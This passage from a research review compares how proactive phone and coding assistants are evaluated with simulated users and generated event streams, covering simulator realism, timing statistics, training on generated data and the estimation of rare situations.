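The paper concludes that the assistants rank in the same order whichever model plays the user. This is roughly true of acceptance, where Claude always leads, but not of success. On success, Claude is 10.5 points ahead of Gemini 3 Flash when GPT-5-mini plays the user, level with it when Claude does, and eight points behind when Qwen does. The only stable result for success is that the smallest assistant comes last.

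The user model also starts each scenario with a written goal, such as putting a meeting from an email on the calendar. Acceptance therefore measures whether the assistant has guessed something the user already wants. The person in the café has no such goal at 10:31, because they don't know that the doctor has moved. A simulated user also has little time to get tired of an assistant in ten turns. Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator leaves out fatigue, mood and differences in how much people trust an assistant.

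### The same idea on an Android emulator

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) runs its tests on an emulated Pixel 8 phone with 23 apps. The assistant has to operate the phone by tapping and typing, and every task starts from the same saved state. Of the 192 tasks, 42 are explicit instructions, 86 are vague requests that depend on the user's preferences, and 64 give no instruction. In the last group, the assistant knows the time, the place and what is on the phone, and can act, ask first or stay silent.

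*KnowU-Bench* has four fictional users, all simulated by GPT-4o: a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother. Each has a profile, which is given only to the simulator, and a log of past phone activity, which is given only to the assistant. The right decision in the same situation can differ between users. One might always order coffee on arriving at the office and another never, and the assistant has to work this out from the log. The newer *iPrefBench* (2026) also hides the profile and lets the assistant question a simulated user, but has only one persona.

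For the tasks without instructions, Chen and colleagues report how often the assistant acts when it should, stays silent when it should, and stops after a refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of 11 models overall, acted in 70.8% of the cases that called for it. Qwen3.5-397B acted in only 31.8% of those cases but had the best rate for staying silent, 73.7%, a difference that a single success rate would not show.

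Claude failed 20 of the 64 tasks. In 12 of the failures it intervened when it shouldn't have, in four it missed an opportunity, in three it failed to navigate the screens, and in one it carried on after the user had refused. Twenty failures are too few to estimate the share of each type precisely, but the model's main problem seems to have been intervening too readily.

The simulated user in *KnowU-Bench* does less than the one in PARE. It answers the assistant's questions but doesn't use the phone itself. If the assistant acts without asking, the test can check whether the action was correct, but not how it affects the rest of the user's day. Chen and colleagues compared their automatic scores with four human experts' scores on 26 runs. This comparison checks the scoring, but not whether GPT-4o, which plays the user, replies as a real user, such as a grandmother, would.

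### How closely simulated users resemble people

The best evidence on how users would have reacted comes from customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent helps a customer by chat. It compared 451 people playing the customer with 31 simulators, using the same agent for both.

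Each simulator received a score from 0 to 100 on six measures: style, how it shares information, how it asks for clarification, how it reacts to errors, how often the agent succeeds, and how it rates the agent afterwards. Its overall score is the average of the six. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, which is the realistic maximum.

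The most important difference for testing an assistant is that simulators were easier to help than people, because they gave more details at once and complained less. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulators also rated the agent more generously. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were higher than people's by 18% of the scale, so a simulated user's stated satisfaction is weak evidence of benefit.

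Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used only the retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the customer. The researchers then had people in four countries do 18 of the tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They define calibration error as the gap between the agent's success rate with simulated customers and its success rate with real ones, averaged across the six levels.

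| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated customer matched speakers of Standard American English much better than it matched speakers of African American Vernacular English. Some of the error in every row may be due to chance, because the researchers assigned each task to a level after only five simulated runs. But all groups had the same tasks and levels, so this can't easily explain the gap between the two American groups. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

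Telling a simulator to behave more like a person has had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the error for some of the worst-matched groups by limiting the simulator's politeness. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues wrote a persona prompt based on their own findings, the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks.

### From customer service to phones

In both studies, the customer starts the conversation, has a task to complete and types full sentences. A phone user instead gets a suggestion they didn't ask for and usually taps, swipes or ignores it, so differences in politeness and message length should matter little. Dialect probably matters less for a tap than for a typed reply, but it could still affect tests such as *KnowU-Bench*, where the assistant asks questions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues say that their results may not extend to other settings, and that each setting needs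 its own comparison with people.

PARE shows that results on simulated phones also depend on the simulator model. Acceptance of Claude's proposals changed by 30 points, compared with nine points in customer service, although the two figures measure different things. It is less certain whether simulated phone users are too agreeable. When Claude played the user, it rejected or left open half of even the best assistant's proposals, which may be stricter than most people would be. Nathani and colleagues compared simulators with one another but not with people, so nobody knows which acceptance rate is closest to that of real users.

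Inattention is probably the largest omission from simulated users. A simulated user in PARE always receives the assistant's proposal, whereas people in the HeartSteps pilot missed about one suggestion a day because the phone was in a bag.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the ranking holds. For phones, the HeartSteps trial allows an easier first check. A researcher could give a simulator the recorded contexts, with and without a suggestion, and compare the steps it predicts with the steps people took. The clearest reaction in the trial was that people responded less to suggestions over time, so a simulator that predicts as strong a response in week six as in week one has missed it.

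## How closely generated streams resemble real behaviour

Simulated users are often easier to help than people, and generated streams may be too tidy in a similar way. Reading through a stream is a weak check for this because every event can be believable by itself while the day as a whole has too few apps, too regular a rhythm or no wasted effort. Researchers therefore compare generated and recorded streams statistically, usually on the mix of events, the gaps between them and their order.

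### The mix of records on a phone

Total variation distance (TVD) compares two mixes by adding up the differences between their shares and halving the sum:

TVD = ½ × Σ |p(i) − q(i)|

Here p(i) is the share of category i in the generated data and q(i) is its share in the real data. A TVD of 0 means the mixes are identical, and 1 means they have no category in common. The TVD is also the share of generated records that would have to change category for the two mixes to match.

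Zhou, Li and colleagues compared the 336 phone records from their simulator, SenWorld, with 1,186 records from their company's existing test set, which contains real users' data:

| Category | Generated | Real | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 61 (18.1%) | 320 (27.0%) | −8.8 |
| Text messages | 93 (27.7%) | 378 (31.9%) | −4.2 |
| Call history | 54 (16.1%) | 224 (18.9%) | −2.8 |
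| Calendar entries | 51 (15.2%) | 213 (18.0%) | −2.8 |
| Notes | 50 (14.9%) | 11 (0.9%) | +14.0 |
| Alarms | 27 (8.0%) | 40 (3.4%) | +4.7 |

The absolute differences add up to about 37 percentage points, and half of that gives a TVD of 0.186. Two random samples of these sizes from the same phones would have a TVD of roughly 0.05, so most of the distance isn't due to chance. But three-quarters of the distance comes from notes, which SenWorld's personas write all day. Without notes, the TVD falls to 0.064.

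The real records are also an odd standard for comparison because they belong to a test set. Their mix partly reflects what the testers wanted to ask about, so 11 notes among 1,186 records may be a poor guide to how many notes people keep. Zhou, Li and colleagues therefore don't claim that the generated records match natural usage. They attribute the shortage of contacts to the fact that SenWorld simulates one day, while people collect contacts over years.

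The generated times of day match the real ones more closely for text messages and calls than for calendar entries and alarms. Zhou, Li and colleagues measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each distribution with the average of the two and also runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). It was 0.064 for text messages, 0.085 for calls, 0.252 for calendar entries and 0.459 for alarms. The two larger differences seem to come from faults in the real data, which a generator tuned to match that data would have copied. A third of the real calendar timestamps fall at 22:00 and a fifth of the real alarm timestamps at midnight, which suggests that someone entered them in batches. Of the generated alarms, 70% fall between 6:00 and 9:00, when people plausibly get up.

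The difference in text length is more worrying. Real text messages average 114 characters and generated ones 53, while real call records average 73 characters and generated ones 20. Zhou, Li and colleagues suggest that real messages may cover several matters at once. If the clinic's message also mentioned parking, an unpaid bill and next month's check-up, an assistant would have more trouble picking out the new building.

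### A day of phone use from ChatGPT

Krüger, Sachdeva and Sobolev (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Screen Time and App Usage*, ran a small early test of generated app logs. They asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, to generate one person's phone use over one day. They used two prompts, a short one they wrote and a detailed one the model wrote, and ran each twice with seed data and twice without. The seed data was a real day from one person's Android phone and included 33 apps.

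| Prompt | Real day as example | Apps | Hours of use | Longest break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | No | 15 and 13 | 6.7 and 2.0 | 7.6 and 8.5 hours |
| Short | Yes | 10 and 18 | 42.3 and 1.6 | 5.7 hours and unknown |
| Detailed | No | 10 and 9 | 6.3 and 5.8 | 7.9 and 7.7 hours |
| Detailed | Yes | 18 and 16 | 15.9 and 8.9 | none in either |

No prompt was best at everything. Only the detailed prompt with an example produced roughly realistic session lengths, with many uses under 100 seconds, but its simulated user never slept. The five most-used apps were always the same as on the real day when the prompt included an example; otherwise the model added other popular apps, such as Netflix and Spotify. None of the generated logs reproduced the real gaps between app uses, which mostly lasted between one and 100 seconds.

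The study covers one person's phone and eight outputs, one of which was a summary instead of a log and another of which had dates without times. A current model is very unlikely to fit 42 hours of phone use into a day, but the shortage of apps could persist for a different reason. The personas in *LogToPersona*, for example, list the 15 apps each person uses most, and a model that writes a log from such a list may rarely go beyond it. Half of the apps on the real phone would then be missing, including the ones that someone opens once a month to pay for parking or check in at a clinic.

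### Regular and bursty timing

People tend to use their devices in bursts, with several actions in a few seconds and then nothing for an hour. The usual measure of this is burstiness:

B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

Here μ is the mean gap between events and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. If events are perfectly regular, σ is 0 and B is −1. If an event is equally likely at every moment, σ and μ are about equal and B is near 0. Values towards 1 mean many short gaps and a few very long ones.

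Suppose a user picks up the phone, triggers five events five seconds apart, and triggers a sixth an hour later. The gaps are 5, 5, 5, 5 and 3,600 seconds. Their mean is 724 seconds and their standard deviation is 1,438, so B = (1,438 − 724) / (1,438 + 724) = 0.33.

Five gaps can't score above one third, however uneven they are, so even such an extreme pattern gets a low score. The ceiling rises with the number of events, so a short generated stream can look less bursty than a long recorded one merely because it is short. B also ignores the order of the gaps, and sleep can inflate it. A phone that logged an event exactly every five minutes for 16 hours and then nothing for eight would score 0.64, although nobody uses a phone that regularly. For phone streams, it makes sense to calculate B over waking hours and also look at the gaps themselves.

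Tang and colleagues calculated B for the times at which people turned to an AI tool in ProAgentBench, their collection of 28,528 computer events. They then gave a language model the same candidate times and let it decide at each whether to interact. B was 0.787 for the people and 0.166 for the model.

The distributions also had different shapes. The people's gaps followed a power law, in which very long gaps are rare but far more common than chance would produce. The model's gaps were closer to an exponential distribution, which results when each decision ignores how long ago the last event was. Since the model chose among real times, night and lunch breaks can't explain the difference. But the comparison covers only visits to AI tools, which make up a quarter of the events.

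In *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between real volunteers in Shenzhen and simulated ones. In 6.6 million records of people joining volunteer tasks, two-thirds of the active volunteers counted as bursty, with a median B of about 0.65. The researchers then simulated 50 volunteers for 60 days by asking GPT-5-mini, at each waking hour when a task was open, whether each volunteer would join. The simulated volunteers had a median B of −0.14, meaning they joined tasks at more regular intervals than chance would produce.

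Much of this regularity is due to the simulator's design. The model saw the available tasks but not when the person had last volunteered, so one decision could hardly lead to another. The researchers then let a statistical rule called a Hawkes process decide when to consult the model. It sets the rate of events at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ α × exp(−β × (t − t(i)))

In this formula, μ is a base rate, not the mean gap, and the sum runs over all earlier events t(i). Each event raises the rate by α, and the increase fades at a speed set by β. For example, if the base rate is 0.1 events per hour, α is 0.5 and β is 1, the rate is 0.6 just after a single event, 0.28 an hour later and 0.12 after three hours. One action therefore makes another more likely soon afterwards, as when a user unlocks the phone to read one message and then answers two others.

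With this rule, the median B rose to 0.37. B hardly changed when the researchers removed the language model and let the rule act alone, so the timing came from the rule. The result is preliminary, because only eight of the 50 simulated volunteers in the main version had the 20 events needed for a score. Stream length also partly explains the gap between 0.37 and the real volunteers' 0.65, since a person with 20 events can't score above about 0.62 and the real volunteers all had at least 50 events.

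Miao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?*, simulated email correspondence by giving language models the roles and past emails of people at Enron, an energy company, and on the mailing lists of an internet standards body. The real correspondence had a burstiness of 0.67 at Enron and 0.83 on the lists. The simulated correspondence died out because nobody started new conversations. When the researchers had a tenth of the people send their real messages at the original times, the conversations continued, but the simulated people wrote too much.

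Miao and colleagues then compared four ways of deciding when a person checks their mail. The table shows the error in two rhythms, where 0 is a perfect match:

| Who or what sets the time | Error in the daily rhythm | Error in the weekend drop |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed schedule for everyone | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| The language model | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Each person's past hours of activity | 0.22 | 0.98 |
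| A Hawkes process with daily and weekly cycles | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The language model showed some skill at timing. It handled weekends far better than a method that sampled from each person's usual hours and ignored the day of the week, but the statistical process was better on both counts. This suggests that a generator should use the model to choose the events and a fitted process to set their exact times. *GenWorld* (2026), a city simulator, divides the work this way, drawing the start and duration of each activity from a national time-use survey.

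A survey can show when people eat lunch and sleep, but not that someone unlocked a phone three times in a minute. Fitting a process to phone events therefore requires at least some recorded phone logs. Notifications need separate treatment because their timing depends on other people and on companies, which a rule fitted to the user's own actions would not capture.

### Detours in real work

In their study of programmers, Li, Jia and colleagues compared recorded and generated traces on timing and other measures. They used the method behind ProactiveBench to generate a matching trace for each of 1,246 developers, giving the model the developer's job background, experience and main technologies. Each generated trace was as long as the real one and could use the same eight types of operation, so differences in length or available operation types can't explain the results.

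| | Real traces | Generated traces |
|---|---|---|
| Types of operation | About 40% cursor selections and 13% switches of view, with editing behind both | Mostly editing and navigation |
| Gaps between operations | Two peaks, near 0.1 seconds and at tens of seconds | One peak, around one second |
| Order | Many different switches between types | A few common ones, such as one edit after another |
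| Detours | Irrelevant files, repeated navigation, reversed edits | Rare |

The two peaks make sense for someone who works in quick bursts and then stops to read or think. The generated programmer performs about one operation per second, which matches neither the bursts nor the pauses. The peak at 0.1 seconds may come partly from the recorder. If opening a file also moves the cursor, for instance, one human action may leave two records a tenth of a second apart.

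The evidence on detours is weaker. Li, Jia and colleagues illustrate them with one example and don't count them across the pairs. In that example, a programmer fixing a crash opens two irrelevant files, returns to the first, adds a check, reverses it and tries again, taking 16 steps. The generated programmer reaches the goal in seven steps without a mistake. But the generated programmer is adding a feature instead of fixing a crash, and finding a fault naturally involves more detours.

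Still, one would expect the usual method to produce too few detours. A model that first sets the user's goal and then writes events leading to it will tend to leave out wrong turns. On a phone, the user in the clinic example might open the map, check the weather by mistake, return to the map and then forget what they were looking for. An assistant has to recognise that most such moments need no help, and a stream in which every event serves a purpose gives it little practice at this.

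The findings of Tang and colleagues and of Li, Jia and colleagues are indirect evidence about phones. Programmers at a desk produce long runs of related actions in one program, while phone use is often short and interrupted. Much of a phone's log also comes from incoming messages, which the user didn't choose. The weakness in timing probably applies to phones too, since it also appears in volunteering and email, but the numbers, such as one operation per second, should not be applied to phones.

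### Movement and daily routines

Location is an important part of most phone streams, and researchers have tested location generators against large recorded collections. *When Plausible Is Not Realistic* (Santos, Viana and Silva, 2026) tests two simulators in which language models direct the inhabitants of a city. The researchers used records of about 500 people from each of two collections, GPS records from the Paris region and phone-network records from Shanghai, and simulated the same number of people for a week or more.

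For Shanghai, they also sampled another 500 real people and compared them with the original group. This comparison, which most realism studies lack, shows how much two groups of real people differ by chance. The errors in kilometres, minutes and hours are Wasserstein distances, the average amount by which the values in one group have to shift to match those in the other.

| Error for Shanghai | AgentSociety | CitySim | Other real people |
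|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between successive places | 8.7 km | 4.0 km | 0.5 km |
| Trip duration | 9.3 minutes | 19.3 minutes | 0.3 minutes |
| Time spent in one place | 4.8 hours | 36.4 hours | 0.3 hours |
| Pattern of the day's route (JSD) | 0.061 | 0.330 | 0.005 |

Both simulators differ from the real group many times more than other real people do. CitySim's more elaborate reasoning about destinations made distances more realistic but left simulated people at home for far too long. In Paris, where the records include the purpose of each visit, AgentSociety got the mix of activities nearly right, with a JSD of 0.030. It was less accurate on transitions between activities, with a JSD of 0.113, and in many areas activity peaked 3 to 12 hours too early or too late. *TrajGenAgent* (2026) describes the same weakness in earlier methods that generate movement as text, where the trips make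 sense but are poorly calibrated in time and space.

Some of this has causes other than the language model. AgentSociety could send a hungry person to any place on the map, whether or not it served food, and more than half of the mapped places in the Paris region were benches, bins, bicycle racks and similar objects. Santos and colleagues also had to rebuild CitySim from its published description, and they ran both simulators on Qwen-2.5-32B, a model from 2024. A simulator with a current model and a better map would probably match real behaviour more closely.

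Real statistics can also make simulated behaviour more realistic. *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior* (2026) reports that, without such statistics, simulated people spent much of the day on biological needs such as eating and sleeping and did almost no work. Each decision made sense on its own, since a tired person should rest, but always putting these needs first left little time for work. Adding demographic and time-use data restored much of the normal working day.

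For *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) filmed a shared office for a week and simulated the five people who were there most. They compared six ways of telling the model about these people, including no description, written personas, examples of whole days, and statistics on when each activity is common and what usually follows it. The statistics brought the mix and order of activities closest to reality, but the simulated days were broken into too many short pieces, and each person's days were too similar to one another.

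Days that are too similar may be the more serious fault when testing assistants. If a simulated user took the same walk at the same time every day, an assistant that learns habits would pick this one up unusually quickly and might look better than it would with a real person. Cheng, Yang and colleagues also found that a simulated group can match the real group on average while its members don't match the real individuals, so a good average doesn't rule this fault out.

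### Training on generated streams

Another way to judge generated data is to train an assistant on them and test it on real events. Tang and colleagues trained two small models on 741 examples from their own collection and, separately, on 741 generated examples. The models decided whether the user needed help at a given moment. About half of the test moments called for help, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

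| Accuracy | No training | Generated examples | Real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 62.1% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.7% | 54.8% | 63.5% |

Real examples were clearly better, but the comparison favours them. They came from the same collection as the test data, so they shared its recording software, labelling method and probably its participants. The generated examples came from a method developed for other work. A fairer comparison would include a model trained on real data from a different group of people, to show how much of the 12-point lead is due to realism and how much to sharing a source with the test data.

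Li, Jia and colleagues trained three small models on real programming traces, generated ones, or generated ones followed by real ones. Their task was harder because the model had to describe what the programmer wanted to do next.

| Correct predictions | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4-9B | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.53% | 2.24% | 1.84% |
| Generated traces | 1.97% | 1.65% | 1.32% |
| Real traces | 5.84% | 4.93% | 3.76% |
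| Generated, then real traces | 7.63% | 6.52% | 5.21% |

Training on generated traces alone made all three models slightly worse. With about 760 test samples, the drop for Qwen is about four predictions, so it is safer to conclude that the generated traces didn't help. The gain from real traces is much larger. But the researchers split their samples by time, so the same programmers and projects probably appear in both the training and test sets. This would give real data the same advantage as in ProAgentBench.

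Generated traces helped when models were then trained on real ones. The models may have learned the general form of the task from the generated traces, then corrected the details using the real ones. The models trained on both also saw more examples, so some of the gain could come from the extra examples alone. In either case, unrealistic data can have some value in training because later data can correct the errors it introduces, but a generated test has no such correction.

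### Whether simulated tests flatter assistants

Li, Jia and colleagues suggest that tests on generated data may overstate how well assistants predict what users want. The best of seven models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, predicted 13.57% of real intents on the first attempt, whereas earlier work had reported much higher scores on simulated benchmarks such as ProactiveBench.

These scores measure different things, because several proposals may satisfy ProactiveBench's reward model, while a prediction on ProCodeBench has to match one particular intent. An assistant could consistently make useful suggestions and still score close to zero on ProCodeBench.

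The scores also depend heavily on what the assistant can look up. In the main test, the models saw only the programmer's recent operations. Li, Jia and colleagues then connected four of them to A-RAG, an agent that can search the project's code over several turns:

| Model | Operations only | With code search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 8.43% | 15.02% |
| GLM-5 | 7.77% | 16.73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.77% | 15.81% |
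| GPT-5.4 | 6.59% | 35.57% |

On the same real traces, GPT-5.4 went from last of these four to first by a wide margin. Its low initial score was therefore due more to missing information than to the difficulty of predicting real behaviour. A programmer's assistant would normally have access to the code, so 35.57% is also the more relevant score.

It is still reasonable to suspect that simulation makes the task look easy. Running the same models on both halves of each pair of traces, with the same scoring, would test this directly. Li, Jia and colleagues scored the models only on the real half, so their low scores show that the task is hard but not whether simulation makes it look easy.

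### Which mismatches would change a score

A stream can differ from real behaviour in ways that don't matter to an assistant, and a small difference can matter a great deal. Li, Jia and colleagues provide useful evidence on this because they removed one type of operation at a time from the real traces:

| Removed | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.57% | 11.46% | 2.77% |
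| Cursor selections | 12.78% | 11.20% | 3.16% |
| Terminal commands | 11.86% | 9.88% | 2.37% |
| Edits | 4.22% | 3.16% | 0.66% |

TVD treats all event categories alike, although an assistant relies on some far more than others. Cursor selections make up about 40% of the trace, so removing them gives a TVD of about 0.40 from the original, more than twice SenWorld's distance from its real data. Yet Claude's score drops by less than a point. Edits make up no more than 13% of the trace, so removing them gives a TVD of at most 0.13, but it lowers Claude's score by more than two-thirds.

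The three models rank in the same order in every row, which is encouraging for anyone who only wants to know which assistant is best. But their starting scores are far apart, and models with closer scores might have ranked differently from row to row.

On phones, the equivalent of edits is probably the content of messages, calls and calendar entries, together with changes to settings and location. In the clinic test, leaving out the single Do Not Disturb event would completely change the right decision at 10:31, while getting the number of screen unlocks wrong would hardly affect the test.

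Unimportant events still matter as a group, because they are where false alarms happen. Suppose an eager assistant catches 90% of the opportunities to help and interrupts at 10% of the moments when it should stay silent, while a cautious one catches 60% and interrupts at 2%. Both face ten opportunities, first in a tidy generated stream with 50 silent moments and then in a real one with 250:

| | Generated stream | Real stream |
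|---|---|---|
| Eager: hits and false alarms | 9 and 5 | 9 and 25 |
| Eager: F1 | 75% | 41% |
| Cautious: hits and false alarms | 6 and 1 | 6 and 5 |
| Cautious: F1 | 71% | 57% |

The eager assistant ranks above the other assistant on the generated stream but below it on the real one, although neither has changed its behaviour. A generator that leaves out detours, discount messages and idle glances at the screen therefore favours assistants that speak too often. This mismatch seems the most likely of those found so far to reverse a ranking.

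Timing matters mainly for assistants that use only recent events. In their tests, Tang and colleagues gave models the events of the last five minutes. In the burst of phone use described earlier, the fifth event arrives while the previous four are still inside that window. If a generator spread the same six events evenly over the hour, they would be 12 minutes apart and each would be alone in the window. This would make little difference to an assistant that uses the whole day's events, so regular timing could give it an unfair advantage over one with a five-minute window.

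Some mismatches with real behaviour may be harmless. SenWorld's messages were half as long as real ones and its personas wrote too many notes, but its test cases still exposed eight faults that the real-user test set had missed. To expose a fault, a stream needs to contain the situation that triggers it, and realistic proportions matter less. They are essential, however, for estimating how often an assistant will annoy people.

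Researchers could measure all this on phones without generating any streams. They could take a recorded stream with reference labels, even out the gaps between events while keeping their order, and run several assistants on both versions. They could then repeat the comparison with the original gaps restored and most of the trivial notifications removed. If evening out the gaps doesn't change the assistants' ranking, builders can accept regular timing in a generated stream. If removing the notifications reverses the ranking, builders should first fix any shortage of trivial notifications in their generated streams.

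## Rare situations and how often they occur

A recorded stream contains only what happened to its participants while the software was logging. This is enough for common events such as discount messages, but a situation like the clinic's silenced call may never come up. Suppose it arises once in 2,000 user-days. Researchers who record 95 people for 30 days, about the size of the FingerTip 20K study, collect 2,850 user-days and can expect 2,850 / 2,000 = 1.4 cases. The chance that they record none is

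P(none) = (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance of the situation on one user-day and n is the number of user-days. Here it comes to (1 − 1/2,000)^2,850 = 0.24, so about one such study in four would miss the situation completely.

| Collection | User-days | Expected cases | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps streams in ProactiveStream | 367 | 0.2 | 83% |
| 95 people for 30 days | 2,850 | 1.4 | 24% |
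| EmoPhone | about 8,400 | 4.2 | 1.5% |

Even EmoPhone would probably contain only a handful of cases, too few to show whether an assistant handles the situation well or just got lucky. Researchers would have to record 2,000 people for 30 days to expect 30 cases. Yet an assistant with a million users would encounter the situation about 500 times a day.

The formula assumes that user-days are independent and that each has the same chance of containing the situation. Real situations happen more often to some people than to others. If one person in 100 has this problem once every 20 days and the rest never have it, the average is still one case in 2,000 user-days. But the chance that a study of 95 people records none rises from 24% to 47%, because the study may not include anyone who has the problem. Recording more people therefore helps more than recording the same people for longer.

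When a recording contains no case at all, the same formula gives an upper limit on how common the situation could be. Setting P(none) to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the form that *CORE-RL* (2026) uses for AI systems that finish a test without failing. This is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 2,850 user-days without a silenced call from a clinic, the situation could still occur as often as once in 950 user-days, or over 1,000 times a day among a million users. This limit also assumes independence, so it is too low when situations cluster.

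### Ordinary events in rare combinations

Some events are rare in themselves, such as an earthquake warning, but a situation can also be rare because it combines several common events. For example, people often make appointments, silence their phones and miss calls, but Do Not Disturb rarely silences a clinic's call about a late change to an appointment. If a user has an appointment on one day in 50, the clinic calls about a late change before one appointment in ten, and Do Not Disturb silences a quarter of those calls, this happens on 1/50 × 1/10 × 1/4 = 1/2,000 of days.

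The last of these shares has to be measured only among such calls. Using the share of the day the phone spends on Do Not Disturb, say 5%, would give an estimate of one case in 10,000 days. If people tend to silence their phones before appointments, that is a fifth of the true rate.

Recordings are more useful for rare combinations of common events than for rare events. A log of 2,850 user-days probably contains plenty of silenced calls and calendar reminders, so a builder can copy their format and timing and has to invent only how they combine. The same log may contain no earthquake warning to copy.

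Combinations are also hard to cover by hand. Zhou and colleagues say that manually written cases miss the unusual combinations found on real devices. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations, not counting events on the phone. A program can go through them all or pick them at random.

In *PROEVENT*, Li, Pan and Wang use random draws to choose each step in planning an event. A step can change a detail, refer to another event ("the same room as last time") or leave a detail open for now, and each attempt can succeed or fail. The assistant has to keep the user's timetable correct.

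This method produces far more changed and cancelled plans than a month of one person's messages is likely to contain. In tests with this data, DeepSeek-V3.2 altered the timetable at 96.5% of the steps that required no change. It made 54.1% of the required deletions, and only 38.4% of its deletions were correct. Adding off-topic chatter made little difference to the models, but they did clearly worse when the chatter concerned other people's events or plans that had fallen through, so those distractions are more worth generating.

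### Cases on request

Once a builder has described a situation, a generator can produce a hundred versions of it without waiting for any of them to happen. Kaur's calculation, made for tests of harmful AI output but applicable to any failure, shows how many days of ordinary observation this can replace. Suppose a faulty assistant fails on one ordinary day in 1,000 and a sound one on one day in 2,000. A day without a failure is almost no evidence of which one is running. If a targeted case makes the faulty assistant fail 90% of the time and the sound one 10%, a single pass is as strong evidence that the assistant is sound as about 4,400 ordinary days without a failure.

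The saving depends on that gap between 90% and 10%. A case that both assistants fail 90% of the time can't show which is better, however rare or interesting it is.

Someone also has to think of the situation first. The storylines available in *LifeBench*, for instance, fall into seven categories that Cheng and colleagues chose beforehand, such as health, money and family. *D-GARA* (2025), a test for AI agents that operate phone apps, interrupts the agent with problems from five categories:

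- low battery or overheating
- a lost or changed network connection
- an app that crashes or freezes
- a request for permission
- an update prompt or feedback form

Testers can extend the list by editing a configuration file. Until someone adds a call from a clinic, no run of the test will include one.

A language model can help write the list. Nathani and colleagues had one generate the stories for PARE's scenarios, then checked each scenario themselves. Human checkers can remove an implausible story, but they are less likely to notice a missing one. The model may also omit the same situations that the tested assistant handles badly. User complaints and support requests are probably a better source of ideas. Even a single recorded case is valuable because it proves that the situation occurs and gives the generator an example to vary.

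### One day in matched versions

A hundred generated mornings that all end in a silenced call from a clinic would be a poor test, because an assistant could pass by announcing every clinic call. The builder also needs mornings that look almost the same but in which the assistant should stay silent.

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ProMemAgent*, built a benchmark on this principle, called CPMBench. It tests whether an assistant can notice a need and act on it much later, for example when a user runs out of oat milk and passes a grocery shop two days afterwards. The assistant receives written descriptions of what a person wearing smart glasses sees and hears, together with their phone notifications. Each of the 250 scenarios comes in four versions:

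| Version | What happens | Right decision at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The need arises, and the user later has a chance to deal with it | Help |
| State change | The need arises, but an event in between resolves it | Stay silent |
| No formation | An ordinary event replaces the one that created the need | Stay silent |
| Negative | The need arises, but the final event offers no chance to deal with it | Stay silent |

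Each of the four versions has 200 events, and the assistant makes its decision at the last one. On average, 114.5 events separate the decision from the event that created the need. The versions differ in only a few events, so any difference in the assistant's behaviour must come from those events or from randomness in the model.

Three annotators wrote the first 100 scenarios from everyday experience. Language models then wrote more in the same style, and people removed the implausible and repetitive ones.

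The Do Not Disturb example fits the first three versions:

| Time | Help needed | Need resolved earlier | Need never created |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:05 | The user turns on Do Not Disturb | The user turns on Do Not Disturb | The user starts a playlist |
| 10:05 | The user checks the weather | The user turns off Do Not Disturb | The user checks the weather |
| 10:31 | The clinic calls and the phone is silent | The clinic calls and the phone rings | The clinic calls and the phone rings |
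| Right decision at 10:31 | Alert the user | Stay silent | Stay silent |

To get all three versions right, the assistant has to know whether Do Not Disturb is still on. The record at 10:31 should therefore show only an incoming call, because adding that Do Not Disturb had silenced it would give the answer away. The change at 09:05 also affects events the builder didn't mean to change. At 09:40, the friend's message about dinner arrives silently in the first two versions but makes a sound in the third, so such details should be generated by a simulated phone in each version. Ending the stream at 10:31 saves the builder from writing three different continuations.

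Xu and colleagues tested assistants on 100 of the scenarios, or 400 timelines. The table shows the share of needs each assistant correctly helped with and how often it spoke in the three silent versions.

| Assistant | Needs met | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMemAgent | 66.7% | 4.3% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.4, given the whole history | 77.2% | 24.0% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4.1, given the whole history | 48.8% | 5.3% | 60.3% |
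| GPT-5.4, given ten similar past events | 19.5% | 6.3% | 28.9% |
| ContextAgent, given no past events | 22.8% | 43.3% | 19.9% |

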